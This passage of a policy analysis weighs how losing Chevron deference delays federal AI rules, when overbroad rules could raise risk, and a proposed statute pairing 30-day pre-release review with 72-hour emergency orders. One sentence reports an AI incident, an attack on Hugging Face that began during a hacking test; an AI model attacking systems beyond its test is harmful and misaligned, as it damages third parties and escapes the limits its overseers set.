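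The calculation assumes that the replacement rule survives, which understates the effect of losing deference. If every replacement faces the same odds in court and takes another three years after each loss, the expected times become 2.9 and 4.3 years, and the difference grows to about sixteen months. The calculation also attributes the whole fall in the win rate to *Loper Bright*, which is probably an overestimate. With the fairer baseline of 71 percent, the difference shrinks to five months. A rule can also fail even if the court accepts the agency's reading, and many of the cases had nothing to do with new technology.

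The assumption about how long it takes to replace a rule matters most. If a court holds that the old statute does not cover AI at all, the agency cannot write a better rule and has to wait for Congress. The two win rates differ by 20 percentage points, so each year that a replacement takes adds 0.2 years to the expected delay from losing deference. If Congress needed ten years to respond, that delay would be two years instead of seven months. Losing deference therefore does more harm when Congress is slow, especially to an agency with only old statutes.

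The extra delay comes after a defeat in court, when the leading models will probably be far more capable than when the agency began. A seven-month delay could matter more at that stage than at the start.

### When a federal rule could raise the risk

The calculation treats every year without a rule as a loss, but a bad rule could be worse than none. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began during a hacking test. If the agency required such tests from every developer without requiring secure test environments, it could cause the kind of incident it wanted to prevent. Developers might also concentrate on passing the required tests and neglect dangers the agency had not thought of.

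The June 2026 order shows how an overbroad restriction can interfere with safety work. Rozenshtein noted that barring foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Rasser worries that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models, which American regulators would have less control over. Officials might also use broad powers against companies they dislike. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that letting the government help choose who gets early access to new models could lead to "potential weaponization" against firms in conflict with the administration.

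Deference can protect a harmful rule when the dispute is about what the statute covers. If the agency read "release" to include giving outside safety researchers access to a model, those researchers could not examine it until the tests required before release were finished. Dangerous flaws might then go undiscovered for longer. A court that interprets the statute itself can reject that reading, which *Chevron* might have required it to accept as reasonable.

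Independent review does much less to correct a rule that is lawful but unwise. If Congress leaves the choice of tests to the agency, a judge will review that choice only for whether it is arbitrary and capricious. Researchers who warned about insecure test environments during the comment period could force the agency to respond, but they could have done that under *Chevron* too.

An agency's mistakes are also easier to correct than a court's. An agency can withdraw or narrow a testing rule that turns out badly, though this may take years, whereas only Congress can overcome a court's reading that wrongly excludes AI agents from the statute. This is a reason to give agencies broad discretion over tests and reports, which take developers time and money but seldom do permanent damage. A power to ban a model needs tighter limits because officials can misuse it more easily. LawAI, the institute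 that published Bullock's forecast, similarly wants governments to "aggressively" adopt policies that improve safety with little harm to innovation, so that governments can still make good decisions later.

Rasser proposes a statute that would combine speed with such limits. An independent agency would review models for 30 days before release. If there were a credible and acute threat, it could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. The government would have to prove its case with an independently validated finding and explain it in writing within 30 days, subject to court review. If officials missed the deadline, the order would lapse.
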